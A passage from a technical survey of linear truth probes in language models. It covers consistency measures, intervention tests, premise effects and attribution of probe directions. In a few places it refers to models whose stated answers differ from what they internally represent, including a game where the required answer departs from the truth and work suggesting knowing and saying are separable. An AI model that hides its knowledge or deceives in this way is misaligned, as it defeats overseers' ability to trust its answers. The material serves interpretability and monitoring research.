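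Asking for a judgement improved transfer from arithmetic to facts in the Llama models, but the neutral openings did not. For probes trained on A1 and tested on F0 to F2, the mean AUROC at layer 25 rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes trained on A2 transferred poorly from bare equations but reached 0.96 with the instructions. In the Gemma models, transfer from counting to simple facts improved most clearly. No instruction made probes trained on simple facts work on counting.

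A researcher using a probe on a chat model should train it on prompts like those it will be used on. A probe trained on bare statements may classify them accurately and still fail when a user asks the model to check something.

### Polarity in harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh and colleagues apply the negation test to probes trained without labels, using statements that express or reject prejudice. Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, starts from pairs of a safe and a harmful statement. For example, "Feminists advocate equality" is safe, and its harmful counterpart claims that feminists are not interested in equality and hate men. Each statement gets a "Yes" and a "No" version, and they train an ordinary CCS probe on these versions.

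This gives four outputs for every pair. Let s₊ and s₋ be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and with "No", and h₊ and h₋ those for the harmful one. CCS training encourages s₊ + s₋ = 1 and h₊ + h₋ = 1, but nothing in the loss connects the safe statement with the harmful one. Agreeing with the safe statement should amount to rejecting the harmful one, so s₊ should be close to h₋, and s₋ close to h₊. Two measures check this:

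Polar Consistency = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] · sign(s₊ − h₊) · sign(h₋ − s₋)

Contradiction Index = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

Despite its name, the best value of Polar Consistency is zero. It becomes negative when the probe prefers the safe statement with one answer and the harmful statement with the other. The Contradiction Index ranges from 0 to 2 and is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements together. The paper illustrates them with invented outputs:

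| Case | s₊ | s₋ | h₊ | h₋ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The first two rows have nearly the same values, so the measures show whether a probe is consistent but not which side it favours. A useless probe can also score well. For example, a probe that outputs 0.3 for every text has a Polar Consistency of 0 and a Contradiction Index of 0.18. The CCS loss penalises such a probe, but the two measures don't, so they are informative only together with the probe's accuracy at separating safe from harmful statements.

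Sadiekh and colleagues tested every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Their mixed dataset has 622 pairs, some differing by a negation and others by a freer rewording. A second dataset has 625 pairs that differ only by a negation. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of its harmful statements and 47.5% of its safe ones, so a probe that only detects the word can't separate the two groups. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

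In models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy exceeded 62.5% at about half of the layers and reached 75% at 28% of them. In smaller models, it reached 75% at only 1.6% of the layers. Sadiekh and colleagues restricted the comparison of the two measures to models that separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy somewhere in their depth, a selection that requires labels. For the larger models, the average absolute differences were:

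| Comparison | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|
| Negated pairs and mixed pairs | 0.030 | 0.073 |
| Pairs with "not" and pairs with "ttt" | 0.274 | 0.322 |

Removing the meaning of "not" affected the results much more than changing the wording of the contrast. This control is convincing evidence that the probes use the meaning of the negation and not just the position of an extra word. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and better values on both measures than their base versions.

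But the probes were far from perfectly consistent. At layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41. If a probe's four outputs agree perfectly, with q for the safe side and 1 − q for the harmful side, the index is 2q(1 − q). In that case, an index of 0.41 means outputs of about 0.71 and 0.29, compared with 0.5 for a probe that favors neither side.

Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the measures reveal knowledge encoded in the model, including harmful beliefs that its output may not show. The data can't establish what kind of knowledge this is. The two statements in each reworded pair aren't strict negations of each other, so both could be false, and the logical requirement holds only approximately. In both datasets, the statements that count as safe are also ones that most people would find acceptable to say, so a probe for social acceptability would reverse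 its answer under "not", as a truth probe should, and get the same scores.

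## Whether the model uses the direction, and how premises change it

A probe can pass every test of accuracy and consistency and still read something the model never uses. Suppose a model records whether a statement is true in one coordinate of its activations, which later layers read when the model answers questions. The model also writes a copy to a second coordinate, which no later layer reads. Because both coordinates hold the same values, a probe on the copy is exactly as accurate as a probe on the original, and just as consistent across negations and implications. Comparing a probe's outputs with labels, or with each other, therefore can't show which coordinate it reads.

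### Testing a direction by changing it

To find out, a researcher changes the activation and runs the rest of the model. Let θ be the probe's direction, with length 1. The activation x can be shifted along θ, or lose its component along θ altogether:

Shift: x + αθ

Removal: x − (θ·x)θ

If the model's answers depend on the direction, they should change. In the example, changing the copy would have no effect.

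A large enough shift in any direction disrupts a model, so the effect of shifting activations along the probe's direction has to be compared with that of an equally large shift in a random direction. This baseline is weak because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature, and later layers may hardly respond to it. A stricter baseline would be the difference between the average activations of two random groups of the statements, scaled to the same length, because that direction lies where the activations vary.

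Opposite shifts along a direction should also have opposite effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a direction that fails this check, even though a probe could use it to decode whether the model's answers were correct. Shifts either way had similar effects, which depended on the size of the shift, and the few answers that changed came mostly from the same borderline questions. A refusal direction did control whether an answer opened with a refusal. According to the paper, a model can refuse any question in the same way, but a correct answer requires a specific fact that no single direction can supply. A fairer test of a truth direction would therefore have the model judge a given statement.

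*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different control. It shifts activations both ways along the direction and compares the change in the log-probability of the correct answer with the change for random words. This comparison cancels out any effect that is the same for all words.

These controls show whether a shift has an effect, but not how large it should be. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) solves this for birth years in Llama-2-7B by transplanting the component along a direction from one person's activation to another's. If the model uses that direction, its predicted birth decade for the second person should move towards the first person's. The paper compares probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the outcomes of such transplants. It argues that probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) favour features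 that fail this transplant test.

### Separating and translating directions

An accurate probe can also fail when used for intervention, for a geometric reason. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the separating direction n, which is used for classification, from the translating direction t, which is needed for intervention. The direction n is perpendicular to the boundary between the activations of true and false texts, while t is the direction in which the activation of a true text has to move to become that of its false counterpart.

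Suppose activations have two coordinates. Truth adds (1, 0) to the activation and falsehood subtracts it. Another feature, such as how formal the text is, adds either 2 or −2 times (1, 1), regardless of truth:

| Other feature | True text | False text | Sum | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (4, 4) | (2, 0) |
| −2 | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | (−4, −4) | (2, 0) |

The translating direction t is (1, 0), because subtracting (2, 0) turns either true text into its false counterpart. The first coordinate alone can't separate the true texts from the false ones, because it is 3 and −1 for the true texts and 1 and −3 for the false ones. The direction n = (1, −1) separates them perfectly, with a projection of 1 for both true texts and −1 for both false ones. The angle between n and t is 45 degrees.

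The vectors n and t differ because the other feature also changes the first coordinate, which encodes truth. If that feature varied along (0, 1) instead, n and t would both be (1, 0).

In the table, the sums lie on the boundary, since the projection of (4, 4) onto n is zero, while the differences lie along t. The consistency term of CCS favours small sums and so leads towards n. Contrastive eigenproblems return a single vector for both n and t. In this example it is about (1, −0.88), which is much closer to n. Schouten and Bloem leave a method for finding n and t separately to future work.

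Suppose a researcher uses n to make the true text (3, 2) look false. The shortest shift that changes its projection from 1 to −1 leads to (2, 3). No text in the table has this activation, which corresponds to a false text with the other feature at 3 instead of 2. If later layers use the projection onto n to determine truth, the intervention works but also changes the other feature. If they use the first coordinate, they get only half the intended change, because that coordinate falls from 3 to 2 instead of to 1. A weak effect may therefore mean that the probe found a good boundary but a poor direction for the shift.

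Removal has the same problem. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which implies that removing a single direction erases all linear information about truth only if that direction is the difference between the true and false averages. In the example, that difference lies along the first coordinate, and deleting it makes true and false texts identical. Removing the component along n instead leaves the true texts at (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) and the false ones at (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). A new linear probe could still classify three of the four correctly, and the model might too.

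The difference of averages can also be affected by the other feature. If most true texts had the other feature at 2 and most false ones at −2, part of the difference would lie along (1, 1). Contrast pairs that keep the other feature the same avoid this.

### How far a shift changes the verdict

Marks and Tegmark compared directions from several kinds of probe on LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. They first tested which activations affect the model's verdict on a statement. In a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, they replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The replacements affected the verdict at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the prompt. They intervened at the end of the statement because the model can store information about the whole statement there.

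The probes learned from statements about cities or comparisons of numbers, but the interventions used Spanish–English translations. Each prompt contained two labelled translations and a third for the model to judge. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They then measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the normalised effect is

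(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

The effect is 0 if the shift does nothing and 1 if it raises D for false statements to the value for true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a shift that raises D for false statements to 0.1 has an effect of 0.5.

The table shows part of the results. CCS used pairs of a city statement and its negation, or "larger than" and "smaller than" versions of a comparison:

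| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Comparisons, both versions | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
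| Comparisons, both versions | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Comparisons, both versions | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

On the 13B model, the difference of averages had much larger effects than logistic regression or CCS, although all three classified the translations about equally well. The geometry predicts this if logistic regression and CCS find n. On the 70B model, the gap was smaller and sometimes disappeared.

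Part of the advantage may come from the length of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same probe score as the average true one. The shift's length is therefore the distance between the two averages times the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the line that joins them. The shift is longest for the difference of averages, and half as long for a direction 60 degrees away from it.

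The probes' accuracy did not predict these effects well. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on translations, but on the 13B model it reduced the effect of the difference of averages on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26.

The last two rows make it less clear that these directions represent truth. Their probes learned from nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. They classified some sets of statements worse than chance, yet the difference of averages had an effect of 0.70 on false translations in the 13B model. A direction for likely text could produce the same changes, because truth and the text's log-probability correlate at 0.95 among the translations. Negated translations would make a better test because the correlation there is −0.89. Shifting a false negation towards "likely" should therefore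 not make the model accept it, and might even make the model reject it more firmly.

A successful intervention thus shows that the model uses something along the direction, but showing that it uses truth also requires test data in which truth and its substitutes differ. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the required answer are the same whenever the model talks to an ally, so interventions on those prompts alone couldn't distinguish them either.

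The most general direction may not have the strongest effect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* added directions to the output of the feed-forward network at layer 15. Most directions specific to one kind of truth moved the model towards correct answers, by 0.05 on average, and worked substantially better than directions shared by all kinds. The specific directions mainly strengthened answers that were already correct. The paper suggests that a universal direction may be enough for monitoring a model, but that changing its behaviour requires a specific one.

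### A premise before a hypothesis

These interventions change a statement and measure the verdict on the same statement. An implication connects two statements, so a more direct test of it changes one and measures the effect on the other. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) placed premises before a hypothesis and measured how the probe's output for the hypothesis changed.

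They used two datasets. SNLI contains descriptions of pictures, such as "Four children are playing in some water", which entails "The children are wet". EntailmentBank contains school science questions with supporting facts. One question asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. They support the answer "December" and contradict "June". In the text, they labeled each premise and hypothesis "correct" or "incorrect", and the two versions of the hypothesis form the contrast pair.

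A researcher can keep the hypothesis the same and change only the premise before it, so the wording and prior plausibility of the hypothesis can't account for a change in the probe's output. The output should rise after a premise that entails the hypothesis, fall after one that contradicts it, and stay the same after an irrelevant one. If the researcher scores isolated sentences instead, an accurate probe satisfies most implications without detecting that the statements are related, because a true statement never implies a false one.

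Let p(h) be the output without a premise, p(h; q⁺) the output after a premise that the text calls correct, and p(h; q⁻) the output after the same premise called incorrect. The premise effect PE is p(h; q⁺) − p(h). Schouten and colleagues calculate five error scores:

| Score | Error | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| SV | The premise moves the output the wrong way | max(0, −PE) for entailment, max(0, PE) for contradiction |
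| E1 | Random letters in place of the premise change the output | \|p(h; random letters) − p(h)\| / \|PE\| |
| E2 | An unrelated premise changes the output | \|p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)\| / \|PE\| |
| E3 | A premise called incorrect has the same kind of effect as one called correct | max(0, (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE) |
| E4 | The output depends on what the text calls the premise | \|p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)\| / \|PE\| |

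E3 and E4 penalise departures from opposite policies. Suppose a hypothesis is certain if the premise is true and has a probability of 0.2 if it is false. Under E3's policy, the model should follow the text, giving the hypothesis a probability of 1 when the text labels the premise correct and 0.2 when it labels the premise incorrect. Under E4's policy, the model should use its own probability for the premise. If that is 0.9, it should give the hypothesis 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 in both cases. The two scores always add up to at least 1.

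### What the probes do with premises

The experiments covered Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. Schouten and colleagues trained one set of probes on hypotheses alone and another on hypotheses after affirmed premises. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. Without premises, the average output was about 0.5. "Model's own words" refers to the probabilities that the model gives to "correct" and "incorrect":

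| Probe | Trained with premises | Accuracy | Entailed, premise affirmed | Entailed, premise negated | Contradicted, premise affirmed | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own words | – | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| CCS | no | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Difference of averages | no | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | no | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
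| CCS | yes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Difference of averages | yes | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Every probe responded to premises in the right direction on average, even when trained without them. CCS responded weakly when trained without premises, but as strongly as the difference of averages when its training data included them. Including premises also makes the task easier, because a probe can learn whether a hypothesis fits the preceding text, which has little to do with truth. The probes trained without premises are therefore better evidence that a truth direction takes context into account.

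The probes fail most clearly on irrelevant premises. An E1 of about 1 means that random letters typically changed the output as much as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved E1 for CCS and logistic regression. The larger model was no better, with E1 scores of 1.48 to 1.80 on EntailmentBank at the most accurate layers for probes trained without premises. Because E1 is a ratio, examples where the premise has little effect can inflate it, though Schouten and colleagues used trimmed means to limit this. A probe can still be accurate because random letters may raise one output and lower another, while real premises mostly move outputs the right way.

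*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that, in most cases, relevant context changed truth directions more than random context did. It made this comparison only at the final layer and at a single token position.

Probes respond more strongly to the word "incorrect" on EntailmentBank than on SNLI. On EntailmentBank, calling the premises incorrect reduced the output of CCS for entailed hypotheses from 0.86 to 0.56. These premises are true facts that the model may know, so the drop suggests that the model largely follows the text. On SNLI, the output fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. SNLI's premises describe pictures that the model hasn't seen, so it can't be relying on its own knowledge of whether they are true. The probe may instead detect how well the hypothesis matches the description, even when the text calls the description incorrect.

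A probe can have low error scores and still be inaccurate. Among the CCS probes trained without premises on Llama-2-7B and EntailmentBank, the layer 22 probe had the best overall error rank, but its accuracy was only 34%, and its average output was higher for contradicted hypotheses than for entailed ones. SV is the only error score that uses the labels. The others stay the same if every output p becomes 1 − p, so they can't detect a probe that has true and false reversed.

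### Moving the premise inside the model

Schouten and colleagues also intervened on premises in Llama-2-13B without changing the text. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the following full stop to move affirmed premises towards "false", and measured the hypothesis's position along the same direction.

They compared the difference of averages, logistic regression and Contrast-Consistent Reflection (CCR). CCR is a variant of CCS that requires the two activations in a pair to be mirror images across the probe's boundary. For a unit vector w, it minimises the distance between x⁺ and the reflection of x⁻, which is x⁻ − 2(w·x⁻)w.

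Outputs fell for entailed hypotheses and rose for contradicted ones. If attention had only copied part of the added vector from the premise to the hypothesis, both outputs would have fallen. The model must therefore combine the shifted premise with its relation to the hypothesis, which is much better evidence of inference than a premise effect alone.

The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. Affirmed premises had raised outputs on this model by 20 to 40 points at the most accurate layers, depending on the probe and its training, so the direction carries some of a premise's influence, but probably not most of it. Logistic regression had a smaller effect than the other two methods even though all shifts had the same length, so its weaker effect in the earlier experiment can't be due to shorter shifts alone.

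However, the experiment measures only the probe's output. To show that this inference affects the model's answers, the experiment would also have to record the model's answer about the hypothesis.

### When the premise is false

Suppose a text states that New York is in the southern hemisphere, and a question follows about which month has the shortest days there. If the premise is true, the answer is June, so a higher probe output for "June" is correct given the premise but wrong about the world. Judging by the premise is necessary for reading fiction or a proof by contradiction, but it is a fault in a probe meant to flag false statements in a document. The probe outputs a single number, which can't represent both judgements.

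A premise should still change the model's judgement only of hypotheses that depend on it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports some selectivity of this kind. In simulated conversations, information represented as factual at the start could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Representations of what the conversation was about could change, while those of generic information generally stayed the same. A probe validated on the first message may therefore give reversed results later, even if the model has only adapted to the conversation.

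A false sentence can also influence the model by marking the text as unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and likewise for false ones. A model trained to predict text should then assign falsehoods a higher probability after a false sentence. In the paper's experiments, false sentences earlier in the text lowered the probability of the correct answer. Taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements and adding a multiple of it to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again.

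This would make sensitivity to an unrelated false sentence reasonable as a prediction about the text. But making such a prediction is different from judging whether the next statement is true, and it doesn't explain why random letters have an effect.

### Where a probe's direction comes from

Interventions on a direction test what happens after the probe's layer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked backwards to find what produces the direction. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with transcoders, which approximate the networks' outputs using a small number of active features. They then graphed how much each feature contributed to the probe's score θ·x. Such graphs usually show contributions to the next token instead.

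They then removed features that contributed only to the probe, only to the next token, or to both. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

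Removing the features specific to the probe cut the toxicity score by more than half without changing the next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying depend on separate mechanisms. The evidence is weaker for truth, where removing the probe-specific features lowered the truthfulness score by 29%, while removing the shared features lowered it by 93%. On Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-specific features barely changed the truthfulness score.

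The features behind the truthfulness score also suggest that the probe relies partly on its training data. One feature that pushes the score towards "false" responds to the names of cities and countries, and another that pushes it towards "true" responds to factual claims in the style of news reports. A place name alone doesn't show whether a statement is false, so these features may reflect which kinds of statement were common in each class.

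An unchanged next token doesn't show that the model ignores truth, either, because many continuations are equally suitable after a true or a false statement. The experiment would be more informative with prompts like those of Marks and Tegmark, in which the next token labels a statement true or false. If removing the features specific to the probe left that label unchanged, the probe would probably be detecting a by-product that the model doesn't use to judge truth.
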